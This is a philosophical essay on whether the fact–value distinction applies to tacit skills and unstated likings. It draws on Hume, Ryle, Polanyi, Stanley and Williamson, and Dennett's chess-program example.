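# Whether the Fact–Value Distinction Covers Tacit Knowledge and Tacit Values

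## The fact–value distinction and knowledge that is not put into words

The fact–value distinction is the claim that describing how things are ("the stove is hot") differs in kind from evaluating them ("cruelty is wrong") or saying what ought to be done. The distinction was very important in twentieth-century ethics. Roger Crisp (1998), in *Fact/value distinction*, notes that philosophers still debate what values are, how anyone could know about them, and what a value judgment is.

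Nearly all the examples in this debate are sentences, but much of what people know and care about is never put into words. They can balance on a bicycle, recognize a friend's face in a crowd or dislike a stranger's tone of voice without being able to write down what they know or what they object to. Whether the distinction applies to such cases depends on which version of it is meant and on what it means for knowledge to be unstated.

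### Propositions

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses. "The earth moves" and "La terra si muove" are different sentences that express the same proposition, so Galileo and a modern English speaker can believe the same thing (an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*). A proposition is true or false depending on how the world is, and people can take different attitudes to it. Galileo believes that the earth moves, while Bellarmine fears that it does. Propositions also support inference. Anyone who accepts that if it rains it pours, and that it is raining, has to accept that it is pouring.

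Philosophers disagree about what propositions are. Gottlob Frege thought they were abstract objects outside space and time, whereas Jerry Fodor held that believing one means having a sentence-like representation of it in the brain. On either view, a knack for whisking does not seem to be a proposition, because a proposition is something one can believe, deny and argue from.

### Four forms of the distinction

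The best-known text on the fact–value distinction is the last paragraph of David Hume's *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume complained that writers on morality begin by proving the existence of God or making observations about human affairs, then move without notice from propositions containing "is" to propositions containing "ought". Since an "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", he wanted these writers to explain how it could be "a deduction" from statements of an entirely different sort. His complaint is thus about what writers may assert on the basis of what they have already asserted.

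The inferential form of the distinction is that no "ought" follows from "is" alone. Charles Pigden argues in *Hume on Is and Ought* that Hume meant this as a point of logic. Logicians of the time held that a valid conclusion contains only what the premises contain, so premises without an "ought" cannot yield a conclusion with one. The same is true of other words. Pigden observes in *Naturalism* that nobody can derive a conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that never mention them, and nobody takes this to show that statements about hedgehogs are disguised commands.

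The slogan needs repair because the logician Arthur Prior found valid arguments that violate it. For example, from the premise that the English commonly drink tea, it follows that either they do or every New Zealander ought to be shot. Pigden replies that the content of the clause about New Zealanders is irrelevant, since the argument would still be valid if the clause were "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs". Gillian Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* treats the thesis as one of a family of barriers to inference. In her later book *Barriers to Entailment* (2023), the test is to vary which possible worlds count as ideal while holding everything else fixed. Such changes can alter the truth value of a normative sentence but not of a descriptive one. Russell proves that descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion unless their truth keeps the conclusion true whichever worlds count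 as ideal. Prior's argument falls under this exception.

These proofs settle less than people once hoped. Pigden (2025), in a review of *Barriers to Entailment*, points out that Russell's method also shows that no statement about the future follows from statements about the past, and nobody infers that statements about the future lack a truth value. Russell's theorem is also about sentences. A cook's knack is not a premise or a conclusion, so the inferential form of the distinction does not apply to it until someone finds a sentence to stand in for it.

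The semantic form concerns what sentences mean, so both its strong and weak versions apply only to what is put into words. In the strong version, "promise-keeping is right" amounts to "Hurrah for promise-keeping!" or "Keep your promises!", and is not really true or false. The weaker version allows that it is true or false, and holds only that no combination of non-moral words means the same as "good". G. E. Moore argued for this by noting that one can sensibly ask whether what is pleasant is good, which would be a silly question if "pleasant" and "good" were synonyms. Pigden replies that "water" and "H2O" are not synonyms either, yet they stand for the same stuff, so two words can differ in meaning without standing for different properties.

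The psychological form of the distinction applies to states of mind rather than sentences. It separates beliefs, which are at fault if they fail to match the world, from desires, which a change in the world can satisfy. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit". On the standard modern account, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, belief and desire are both attitudes to propositions. Hume, however, wrote that reason is the discovery of truth or falsehood, and that passions, volitions and actions cannot be true or false, "being original facts and realities, compleat in themselves", so only one side of his distinction involves propositions. An unstated liking fits Hume's picture easily enough. Unstated knowledge is harder to place because it has no statement attached to it, like a passion, yet a person can go right or wrong by relying on it, as with a belief.

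The last form of the distinction is metaphysical and concerns whether values are part of the world. Crisp states it as the view that no states of affairs are values. Hume argued for something like it by considering a wilful murder. He said that someone who examines it "in all lights" finds passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no vice until they look inward and find a feeling of disapproval. He compared vice and virtue to colours, heat and cold, which the philosophy of his day located in the perceiver.

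Pigden warns that people often confuse logical claims of this sort with claims about meaning or about what exists, neither of which follows from the logical claim. The metaphysical form has one advantage here, because it does not depend on anyone stating anything. But it does not help to distinguish which of a person's mental states are valuings and which are knowledge, since people value things even if the world contains no values.

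### Three senses of "tacit"

Two mid-twentieth-century writers, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi and Gilbert Ryle, did most to make unstated knowledge a philosophical topic. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, began with skills. He could say that he knew how to ride a bicycle, but not how he kept his balance on it. Polanyi thought that a person relies on such particulars while attending to something else, and loses their meaning by attending wholly to them. Ryle approached skill through the theory of intelligence. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them and can recite them on demand, but still plays stupidly. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is not a stock of known truths. He supported this with a regress argument, since considering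 a maxim is itself something one can do well or badly. In *The Concept of Mind*, he made a similar point about taste. A wit cannot cite the canons by which he makes and judges jokes, and people can exercise aesthetic taste well without having formulated its canons.

A cook making a butter sauce takes it off the heat just before it gets hot enough to split into grease and curds. She is responding to some cue, perhaps the shine on the surface or the drag on the whisk, but she cannot say what it is. She also cares about the texture, and will throw out a sauce that most diners would eat happily. When asked what was wrong with it, she can only say that it wasn't right. She seems to know when the sauce is about to split and to value a particular texture, without being able to state the cue or the standard.

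"Tacit" could mean several things here. In a mild sense, knowledge is tacit if it has not been put into words but could be. A skilled worker may never have explained how she knows when to stop because nobody has questioned her properly. With patience, or a film of her own hands, she might say, "I stop when the bubbles at the rim slow down". Much of what anyone believes is tacit in this sense. To borrow an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person might believe for most of a lifetime that a certain descendant of Hegel was born in Louisville, and hardly ever think of it. Such beliefs pose no special problem for the fact–value distinction, because once they are stated, they can be classified as factual or evaluative like any others.

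A second possibility is that she has a representation of the cue but cannot become conscious of it. The usual comparison is with grammar. On one disputed view, speaking a language requires knowledge of its grammar, though speakers plainly have no conscious grasp of most of it. The unconscious desires of Freudian theory would be the counterpart among values. If the cook is like this, she has a representation with conditions under which it is true or satisfied, and an investigator might find it even though she never will.

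It is also possible that she has no stored content of the relevant kind. Ryle held that a skill is a disposition, or a complex of dispositions, and on that view nothing inside the cook has to mean "about to split" for her to move the pan in time. He distinguished a skilled person from a well-regulated clock or a well-drilled circus seal because a skilled person is ready to catch lapses and correct them. The cook, for example, allows for a heavier pan or colder butter. If her skill is only this kind of readiness, there is no hidden sentence in her to find.

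Ryle thought that philosophers covered up this possibility whenever they said that skilled people know the rules "implicitly". He called the move a "shuffle", because someone could acknowledge all the rules and still perform like a fool. His objection shows that having the rules is not enough for having the skill, but it leaves open that rules, or something like rules, are part of what makes people skilled. An observer also cannot tell just from the cook's timing whether she has a representation she cannot access or no representation at all. She may even have a representation of her cue but none of her standard, or the reverse.

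### Whether it is enough that dispositions are facts

One quick way to dismiss the problem is to say that some declarative sentence will describe whatever goes on in the cook. For instance, "the cook tends to take the sauce off the heat just before it splits" expresses a true proposition. An observer with a thermometer and a camera could add hundreds more about her timing and the sauces she rejects, and it seems that propositions would then cover everything tacit.

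The economist Robin Hanson, in *Values Are Facts*, defends a similar view about values in general. He counts as facts the arrangement of the physical world, observations, counterfactuals, and the abstractions that people fit to all of these, such as temperature. He treats a creature's utilities as another such abstraction. To estimate them, an analyst looks for the numbers that best fit the creature's actions, both for how much it values each state of the world and for how likely it considers each state. Hanson also counts as facts about value people's attitudes toward actions and the approval and disapproval that communities use to uphold their norms. For the cook, these three kinds of fact would be the preferences that best fit what she does with the pan, her satisfaction or distaste at the result, and the standards of the kitchen she works in.

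Hanson is right that there are such facts. But a reader who commented on the essay pointed out that "values" is ambiguous. It can mean the things people value, the supposed facts that those things are valuable, or the facts about what people value, and Hanson's argument establishes only facts of the last kind. Hanson had tried to preempt this objection by saying that talk of what is "actually good" seems to be just another attitude toward actions. That may be true, but it is a substantive position on the metaphysical form of the distinction, and it does not follow from the observation that people's preferences are facts. Hanson's own method also keeps the psychological form, since it assigns one set of numbers to beliefs and another to utilities.

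A proposition about a state is also distinct from whatever the state itself carries. "This rubber band springs back after stretching" is true, though the band has no knowledge or desires. The sentence about the cook's tendency could likewise be true of a cook who sees the split coming and loves a smooth sauce, one who prefers her sauce grainy but fears the head chef, or one who moves the pan out of drill, with no thought for the sauce. In a parallel case from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a president's sycophant may have the dispositions of someone who thinks the president good and wise, yet believe the contrary. So the fact that the cook tends to do this does not show whether her disposition carries knowledge, valuing or both.

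It would help to know whether she would leave the pan on the heat if tonight's guests wanted the sauce split, and whether she would change her timing if a new brand of butter made the old cue misleading. Hanson counts counterfactuals as facts, so that view can in principle include the answers. But using them requires a rule for which patterns of response count as knowing and which as valuing. Even a long list of tendencies does not supply that rule, which is what one would want a fact–value distinction for tacit states to provide.

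### Three possible answers

One answer is that tacit states can be translated into propositions. A cook knows that a sauce with *this* look is about to split, and she holds that a sauce ought to have *this* texture, even if she can only point to them. The fact–value distinction then applies to what she knows and values just as it would if she had put it into words. This works only if she herself knows or accepts the propositions; it is not enough for them to be true of her. The translation is most plausible where she could have stated the proposition or stores a representation of it, and least plausible where Ryle is right and her skill has no stored content.

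Alternatively, one can apply the distinction to the roles that states play rather than to sentences. The cook's states fall on the side of fact if they track the condition of the sauce and change when they turn out to have tracked it badly, and on the side of value if they move her to make the sauce one way rather than another. This approach gives up the inferential form of the distinction for such states but keeps a version of the psychological form. The difficulty is that a single state might play both roles, as when her perception of the sauce both tracks its condition and moves her to reach for the pan.

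Another possible answer is that some tacit states fall outside the distinction. When the cook sees the sauce "going wrong", she may not be registering its condition and then applying a preference, but using a single trained way of seeing. Polanyi held a broader view of this kind, that acts of knowing in general involve appraisal. On this answer, the distinction still applies to what she says about sauce, but describing her skill as detecting a fact and applying a value imposes a division that the skill does not have. The same answer need not apply to every tacit state. With some prompting, she might be able to put her standard into words, but never her sense of timing.

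## Whether skills and likings are attitudes to propositions

The most direct way to bring tacit states under the fact–value distinction is to argue that their contents are propositions. Someone who knows how to ride a bicycle would then know some truth about riding, and someone who likes a tune would want something to be the case. Philosophers call this view of skill intellectualism and its denial anti-intellectualism. Ryle, the best-known anti-intellectualist, argued that intellectualism leads to an infinite regress.

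### The regress and the tortoise

Ryle was attacking the doctrine that practical activities are intelligent only because people consider propositions while doing them. Suppose a chess player uses her knowledge of how to play to move her knight to a good square. If intellectualism is true, this is knowledge of some proposition, perhaps that knights are stronger near the centre. If people can use a proposition only by contemplating it, she must have contemplated this one. But contemplating is also something she does, so in doing it she uses her knowledge of how to contemplate. That is knowledge of a further proposition, which she must contemplate as well. She would have to complete an infinite series of thoughts before she could move the knight.

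The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* traces the regress to three assumptions: that know-how is knowledge of a proposition, that doing anything employs know-how, and that people can employ a proposition only by contemplating it. Ryle blamed the first, but the other two are also doubtful. A person who trips and tumbles does not use knowledge of how to tumble, though a clown who tumbles on purpose does. So plausibly only intentional actions employ know-how, and a driver who brakes at a red light need not intentionally contemplate the proposition that the light is red. Carl Ginet went further in 1975 and denied that people need to contemplate what they know to act on it. In his example, he shows that he knows turning the knob opens the door by leaving the room "quite automatically", without formulating any proposition. Stanley's *Know How* (2011) also rejects the idea that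 knowledge of a fact is "inherently contemplative".

Ryle also used a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895 as a conversation between Achilles and a tortoise. In Ryle's version, a pupil accepts the premises of an argument but fails to see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds another proposition, that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts it but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher then adds that if the premises and this new proposition are all true, the conclusion is true, and the same thing happens. Each addition only lengthens the list of premises, but the pupil lacks the ability to get from premises to a conclusion. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is "being able to perform an intelligent operation".

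The tortoise argument is harder to dismiss than the regress about chess, because it does not assume that people contemplate propositions before they act. Stanley replies that the pupil has not understood the premises, since anyone who understands "if" is disposed to draw such conclusions. This reply relies on a disputed theory of meaning. The theory also makes a disposition part of understanding a proposition, so intellectualists who accept it cannot replace every disposition with a proposition. Ryle's own solution is to treat logical competence as a skill, but Corine Besson argues in *Knowing how to reason logically* that this does not explain how ordinary reasoners exercise that competence.

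### Applying a rule without considering it

Jerry Fodor answered Ryle in 1968 by separating the question of whether a skill involves propositions from the question of how people apply them. According to Bartels and May's *What a Theory of Knowledge-How Should Explain*, Fodor agreed that people do not rehearse instructions as they tie their shoes, and said that an intellectualist who thinks they do is "wrong on a point of fact". But a person might still have a language-like representation of the rule, which automatic mechanisms process unconsciously. Similarly, a computer's circuits carry out a program's instructions without needing another program to consider each one. Fodor called a person's relation to such a rule tacit knowledge.

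Skilled people sometimes give confident but mistaken accounts of what they do. Ball players, for example, believe they watch the ball all the way into their hands, but their eyes jump ahead of it. Fodor thought arguments from such cases confuse knowing something with being able to explain it. But an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says it is unclear whether tacit knowledge in Fodor's sense is the same kind of thing as ordinary knowledge of facts.

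Some anti-intellectualists have tried to revive the regress. A driver who remembers to check her blind spot acts intelligently even if she did not intend to remember, and applying the right maxim at the right moment can also be intelligent without being intentional. If every intelligent performance requires know-how, and know-how is propositional, the regress starts again. But Ryle's position faces a similar difficulty. If knowledge of a fact has no effect on action until someone skilfully applies it, it is hard to see why know-how should not need skilful application too. The regress seems to show that a mind must at some point act without further instructions, which both sides can accept.

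Fodor's proposal shows only that a skill could consist in propositions. Whether a given skill does is partly an empirical matter. Michael Devitt, an anti-intellectualist, thinks it would be "soft-minded anthropomorphism" to credit ants with attitudes to propositions merely because they can find their way back to the nest, since a rule can be built into how a nervous system works without being represented in it. For example, a pocket calculator's circuits might embody the rule for carrying digits without storing a statement of it anywhere. Bartels and May reply that crediting ants with such attitudes seems strange only to someone who assumes that grasping a proposition means consciously having a sentence in mind.

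### Knowing, of some way, that it is a way

The most influential modern case for intellectualism comes from grammar. In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson compared "Leslie knows how to ride a bicycle" with "Leslie knows where her bicycle is". The sentence about where the bicycle is means that Leslie knows, of some place, that the bicycle is there. They argued that the sentence about riding works in the same way. On their analysis, a person knows how to F if and only if there is some way *w* of F-ing such that:

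- the person knows that *w* is a way for them to F, and
- the person grasps this proposition under a "practical mode of presentation".

One way is enough, so a person can know how to make pasta with only one recipe.

Critics object that other languages do not follow the English pattern. Russian has a verb for skill, *umet'*, which never takes a that-clause or a question. A Russian speaker can use the ordinary verb for knowing facts to say that John knows how to play the piano, and without contradiction use *umet'* to say that he does not. An intellectualist can answer that the two statements are consistent only because the ordinary verb is about how people in general play, while *umet'* is about how John himself could play.

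The clause about a practical mode of presentation deals with the problem that someone can know that a certain way of swimming is a way for him to swim, yet not know how to swim. Suppose a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes her, and she is right, so he now has this knowledge, but he still can't swim. Mihai Rusu, in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, makes the same point about football: knowing that you should kick the ball in a certain way is not always knowing how to score.

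Stanley and Williamson answered that the beginner knows the right proposition but does not grasp it in the right way. Philosophers already use such ways of grasping a proposition, called modes of presentation, to explain how a person can believe and not believe what seems to be the same thing. John Perry, for example, imagines following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, before realizing that he is the one making the mess. He already believed that the messy shopper was making a mess, but he had not thought of that person as himself. This new thought leads him to stop and straighten the bag. Stanley and Williamson held that grasping a way of swimming practically also brings distinctive dispositions.

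### Whether the practical mode smuggles in the ability

John Koethe objected in 2002 that the practical mode of presentation is just know-how. Glick sets out the argument in *Practical modes of presentation*. Stanley and Williamson accept, at least in one example, that someone who knows how to do something can do it if nothing prevents them. Suppose that Hannah grasps, under the practical mode, that *w* is a way for her to ride a bicycle, but does not know how to carry out *w*. Then she might be unable to ride even if nothing prevents her, which contradicts what they accept. So grasping *w* practically must include knowing how to carry it out. The analysis is then circular, because it makes Hannah know how to ride a bicycle if and only if she knows that *w* is a way for her to ride and knows how to carry out *w*.

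Intellectualists could reply that they never promised a reduction. An assassination is a kind of killing, even if nobody can define assassination in terms of killing alone. Glick thinks this reply fails. Someone regrets that it rained if and only if they believe that it rained and regret that it rained, but this shows only that regret requires a belief, not that regret is a kind of belief. Similarly, Koethe's version of the analysis would show that know-how comes with some knowledge of fact, but the rest of the skill might be something else. Intellectualists could instead deny that know-how comes with ability, but then it becomes mysterious what the practical mode contributes to success.

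Glick himself objects that the comparison with Perry's supermarket fails. Suppose somebody shows Fred, who cannot wiggle his ears, a way of doing it and truthfully tells him that it is a way for him to wiggle his ears. Nobody would say that Fred would know how if only he thought about that way a little differently. A pianist can perhaps think of a difficult passage as "these movements" while she plays, but she can do so because she already knows how to play it. An intellectualist needs the thought to constitute the know-how, and Glick finds no argument that it does.

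In his 2011 book, Stanley suggested that intellectualists can explain the case of the drowning beginner without the practical mode. "You could swim that way" might mean that the beginner could do it after training, or that he could do it in his present state, and only knowing the second would give him know-how. Glick describes a skilled swimmer who forgets how to swim but is still physically able to. If she watches a recording of herself from the day before, she learns how she can swim in her present state, but she would still drown. The practical mode therefore seems hard to do without.

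Carlotta Pavese gives the most developed account of practical modes of presentation. Pavese's earlier paper, *Practical Senses*, models them on computer programs. A program for multiplying may break the task down into additions, or it may treat multiplication as a single step if the machine can do it directly. *Practical Representation* makes the same point with electronic keyboards. One keyboard needs four keys to play a tune, while another has a button that plays all four notes. The two sets of commands represent the same sounds in different ways, depending on what each keyboard can do in one step. The human motor system also has elementary commands, and practice turns sequences of them into new single commands. Representing a task practically means representing it through instructions that one can carry out.

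Pavese argues that motor commands represent tasks, and uses ideomotor apraxia as evidence. One might doubt that they represent anything, since we can explain how pulling a trigger fires a rifle without saying that the trigger represents the shot. Patients with ideomotor apraxia, which is not caused by paralysis or weakness, can explain how to pick up a telephone but fail to mime doing it on request, though they may pick it up normally when it rings. Their movements are not random. Pavese explains the failure by saying that the motor system prescribes a different task from the one the patient intends, which relies on the idea that a command can get its task wrong.

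Pavese has a good answer to Koethe's charge of circularity, which is that instructions eventually break down into elementary operations that a system can perform without first knowing how to. But the account also agrees with much of Ryle's view, because no one can represent a task practically, in this sense, without the ability to perform it. However, ability alone is not enough for know-how. Katherine Hawley imagines a woman, Susie, who smokes to annoy Joe and unconsciously taps on her cigarette packet as she smokes. Joe does not mind the smoke but hates the tapping. Susie annoys him whenever she tries, yet she does not know how to annoy him, and a natural explanation is that she is wrong about what annoys him. Cases like this suggest that at least some know-how requires both a grasp of facts and a practical ability that no list of facts supplies.

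More recently, Stanley and Williamson (2017) have argued in *Skill* that a skill is a disposition to acquire knowledge as the situation requires. A skilled conversationalist comes to know that she should speak now, and a moment later that she should stop. This explains how skilled people cope with situations that no general rule covers. It also means that a tacit skill, which a person has even while asleep, is not an attitude to any one proposition. The attitudes to propositions are the pieces of knowledge that the person acquires when using the skill.

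### How one can and how one ought to

Even if intellectualists are right that every skill involves knowledge of propositions, it does not follow that skill is on the side of fact. In English, "how to F" can mean how one can F or how one ought to F, and the same goes for "when to" and "where to". In an example from Stanley and Williamson, a person who knows where to go for a drink may know which bar is still open, or may know where the good bars are. The first is knowledge of a fact, but the second involves an evaluation.

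Intellectualists do not always read "know-how" the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats it as knowledge of how one could do something, and sets the "ought" reading aside as irrelevant. Stanley and Williamson, however, say that a fielder knows when to raise his mitt if and only if he knows whether he ought to raise it at a given time as the ball approaches. The doctrine that Ryle attacked also involved an "ought", since, as Kremer notes in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, it had people considering "regulative propositions" in particular. Know-how as intellectualists describe it can therefore fall on either side of the inferential form of the fact–value distinction. If one cyclist knows that one can stay upright by steering into the fall, and another knows that one ought to steer into the fall, inferring the second proposition from the first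 requires a premise about what to aim at. Watching them ride would not reveal which proposition either of them knows.

But the fielder's "ought" may be less evaluative than it sounds. "He ought to raise his mitt now if he is to catch the ball" is close to the factual claim that raising it now will lead to a catch. People can also know what they ought to do to achieve an end without valuing the end. Stanley and Williamson observe that a player can use skill to lose deliberately while appearing to try. Such a player knows where she ought to put her racket to return the serve, but puts it somewhere else. Vicious people can have know-how too. *Knowing How to be Vicious* (Matthews 2026) argues that know-how can be part of how some intellectual vices develop and show themselves, and that theories of vice leave this out when they cover only truth and propositional knowledge.

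This treatment is harder to apply to other skills. A good conversationalist knows whether to interrupt, and the natural way to complete "if she is to..." is "if she is to converse well". That goal is evaluative, so one can replace the "ought" with a prediction about what will happen only if one can first say in neutral terms what counts as conversing well. The contents of some skills may therefore be purely descriptive, and those of others partly normative.

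On Pavese's account, a swimmer could know the fact that a certain stroke is a way for her to swim while grasping it through instructions to her muscles. Classifying this proposition as factual would still leave the instructions unclassified. Like other commands, they are neither true nor false, and they are correct or incorrect only relative to what she intends. They neither describe the stroke nor express a view that swimming is worthwhile.

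### Wanting that something be so, and liking a thing

For values, the corresponding view is that every desire is a desire that something be so. On this view, a person who says she wants an apple wants it to be the case that she has an apple, or perhaps that she eats one. The proposition determines what would satisfy her. A wax apple will not do if she wants to eat an apple, but it might if she wants something to paint. The proposition also allows desires to combine with beliefs to explain action. She wants it to be the case that she eats an apple, believes that she will eat one if she opens her bag, and so opens it. Grammar also gives this view some support. In "she wants the car on Friday", "on Friday" usually specifies when she is to have the car, as though the sentence contained an unspoken "to have".

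A hidden proposition is harder to find in love or liking. In "She loved the tune on Friday", "on Friday" gives the time when she loved it, and there is no unspoken verb for it to modify. Michelle Montague, in *Against Propositionalism* (2007), gives examples such as adoring New York, missing Athens and mourning a brother. The object of each attitude seems to be a city or a person. Montague argues that it is, and that not every attitude with an object is an attitude to a proposition.

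Alex Grzankowski, in *Not All Attitudes Are Propositional* (2015), argues for the same conclusion by looking at attempts to translate such attitudes into desires and beliefs. Loving Sally, for example, is not the same as wanting her to flourish, since one can want that for a stranger. Nor is it wanting to be with her, since people love the dead and sometimes love those they would rather not see. Grzankowski also holds that some of these attitudes can vary even when all of a person's propositional attitudes stay the same, in which case no list of desires and beliefs, however long, would be an adequate translation.

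Neil Sinhababu replied in *Advantages of Propositionalism* (2015) that propositional contents give better psychological explanations. Someone's desire that she hear a tune, together with her belief that the radio is about to play it, explains why she turns on the radio. Saying only that she has an attitude of liking toward the tune leaves this unexplained. A defender of propositions can therefore treat liking a tune as a collection of such desires, together with a tendency to enjoy hearing it.

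This is a fair demand, but desires might provide the explanation in particular cases without being all there is to the liking. Someone who likes a tune may want to hear it tonight, to learn who wrote it, and to keep it out of an advertisement, but she may have none of these desires until the occasion arises. She seems to acquire each of them because she likes the tune, which would be puzzling if the liking were just the collection of desires. Sinhababu's side could answer that a disposition to form the desires lies behind them. The tacit part of the liking would then again be a disposition, and only what it produces would be propositional, as with skill on Stanley and Williamson's later view.

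The debate about know-how contains a close parallel. David Carr argued that knowing how to do something and knowing that something is so cannot be the same attitude, because the first has an act as its object and the second has a proposition. John Bengson and Marc Moffett's *Non-propositional Intellectualism* treats know-how as understanding a way of acting, but holds that this understanding depends on attitudes to propositions. Without some such condition, a swimmer from the tropics who has no idea what an avalanche is might count as knowing how to escape one, because he is familiar with swimming motions and these happen to be a way of escaping an avalanche. Glick warns against settling such questions by rephrasing. One could say that a person "ables that he swims" instead of saying that he is able to swim, but this would turn ability into a relation to a proposition without explaining anything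 about ability. The same rephrasing would turn liking a tune into "liking that one hears it".

If Montague and Grzankowski are right, a liking can be a clear case of valuing even though the inferential form of the distinction does not apply to it. Loving New York is not a premise, and no statement contradicts it. But a state can lack a proposition without being a valuing, because people also know cities, friends and tunes by acquaintance. A woman who has lived in New York for forty years may both know and love the city, and neither state has to be an attitude to a proposition.

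## How widely a tacit state can be used

In his essay *A Cure for the Common Code?* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett reported a programmer's criticism of a rival's chess program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was a good guide to how the program played, since an opponent could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. But the program stored no such statement. Its early queen moves were a by-product of other computations.

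The programmer described a belief, but the pattern fits a liking just as well. Perhaps the program wants to win and believes that early queen moves help, or perhaps it prefers moving its queen even when this hurts its chances. It would play the same openings either way. With a human player, changing her aims or her evidence could reveal the difference. If she brings out her queen early because she thinks this helps her win, she will hold it back when she is trying to lose to a child, and she will change her openings after enough defeats. If she loves moving her queen, she may keep bringing it out early in both cases.

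This test is hard to apply to the program. Suppose it chooses moves by adding up points for checkmate, captured pieces and aggressive positions, and it brings its queen out early because of the points for aggression. An engineer who wants it to lose could make it pick the moves with the lowest total. It would then avoid early queen moves, as if it had made them before because it believed they help to win. But she could also reverse only the points for checkmate. The program would then avoid checkmate but still bring its queen out early, as if it liked queen moves for their own sake. Neither change is a better candidate for the one that alters the program's aim, because the program does not keep its aim separate from its estimates of what will achieve it.

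### What the program represents

Jerry Fodor replied to Dennett in *Psychosemantics* (1987), where he defended the view that beliefs and desires are "real, causally involved, determinately contentful states", as Dennett (1988) put it in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*. Fodor also held that such states require sentence-like representations. The queen example looks like a counterexample, because the program seems to have a thought that it does not represent. Fodor answered that a system must represent the thoughts it actually goes through, but need not represent the rules that take it from one thought to the next. If the program does not consult a rule about the queen as a step in its computations, it never has that thought. It does have to represent positions on the board, because it computes with them.

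On Fodor's view, the tendency is neither a belief nor a desire of the program, since both need representations. Chandler (2000) explains in *On Being Inexplicit* that Dennett did not think beliefs and desires had to be internal causes of behaviour. Dennett could therefore still attribute the belief wherever it helps with prediction. But attributing a preference for queen moves predicts the same games, so this does not settle whether the tendency is a belief or a desire.

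Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, agreed with Dennett that such descriptions are useful, but wanted to know what makes them true of a system. He distinguished several ways in which a system can carry information that it does not represent:

- **The order of its steps.** Suppose a program for diagnosing faults in circuits checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. Once it reaches the capacitors, it carries the information that the power supply works, even if it has not recorded this anywhere. A chess program might likewise consider its queen only after finding no acceptable move with a lesser piece. If its designers set its standards with the aggressive play of the later game in mind, few opening moves will pass, and it will turn to the queen too soon.
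- **Its surroundings.** Directions that consist of left and right turns and numbers of houses to count can lead a visitor to Cummins's house without stating where it is. The location is as much in the streets as in the directions. Similarly, a program may have poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights.
- **The rules it executes.** A program may contain the instruction to bring out the queen early and simply carry it out, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. Cummins denied that this amounts to believing or knowing the rule. For that, the system would at least have to represent the rule, use it as a premise in reasoning and assess it against evidence.

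Cummins uses different words in different cases. Cummins describes a program that turns to its queen too soon as making an "assumption" about its other moves. When opponents lure the queen out, Cummins calls early deployment a "goal", though it is the opponents' goal, and calls an executed rule "information". Cummins was not writing about fact and value, but these differences in wording suggest that the tendency itself does not determine which side of the distinction it belongs on.

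Another of Cummins's examples shows how an aim can become part of a state. A novice whose appliance won't start may believe that appliances don't start unless they are plugged in, and infer that she should check the plug. An expert just follows the rule "if it doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in". Cummins rejected the usual view in AI that the two have the same knowledge in different forms, because the expert knows what to do and the novice has to figure it out. But the novice's belief has more uses. If she wants to stop a child from using the appliance, she can infer from the same belief that she should unplug it. The expert's rule doesn't help with this, because it applies only to someone trying to start the appliance.

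### Information below the level of belief

People also have states that carry information and help to cause beliefs but are not themselves beliefs. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, called them "subdoxastic", meaning below the level of belief. A normal adult can usually become conscious of her beliefs and report them, but she typically can't do this with her subdoxastic states. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", which means that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Subdoxastic states lead to only a few beliefs, and few or no beliefs lead to them.

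Stich uses knowledge of grammar as one of his examples. Suppose a speaker's mind stores a grammatical rule, and she comes to believe that Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken if this rule is correct. If she also believed the rule, she could conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Merely having the rule stored in her language system does not enable her to draw this conclusion.

Depth perception is a similar case. Bela Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of dots, one to each eye. When he shifted part of one copy sideways, that part appeared in front of or behind the rest. The visual system must have measured the difference between the two images, but the viewers knew only that some dots looked closer than others.

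In a third example, E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a young woman, one of them retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but could not say why, and generally noticed no specific difference. Stich supposes that something in them registered the size of the pupils. Some might have noticed it if asked, so lack of access cannot be the main reason for denying that they believed the pupils were larger. Stich points instead to inferential isolation. A man who also believed that the earlobes in the photograph were enlarged would probably not have concluded that several features were enlarged.

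As far as the experiment shows, the men registered the enlarged pupils only by finding the face more attractive, so nothing they did separated detecting large pupils from favouring them. Once a man notices the pupils, he has an ordinary belief about their size, which he can use to pick out the retouched photograph or to discount his own reaction.

Gilbert Harman's theory of perception threatened Stich's distinction. Harman argued that perceiving is a kind of inference that starts from retinal stimulation, and that people believe whatever they use in inference. Together, these claims imply that even retinal stimulations are beliefs. Stich accepted that inference may well occur at these levels, but concluded that inference is not confined to beliefs. He also argued that calling the early states "beliefs" would not remove the psychological difference between them and the states people can use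 in general reasoning.

### The rat and the poisoned food

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Gareth Evans connected this kind of isolation to a person's aims. He was replying to Crispin Wright, who doubted that speakers tacitly know a theory of meaning for their language in any useful sense. Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which can form a hundred sentences. One theory gives the meaning of each sentence in a separate axiom. Another needs only twenty-one axioms: one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for how they combine. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, so a speaker's understanding of whole sentences does not show which theory she tacitly knows.

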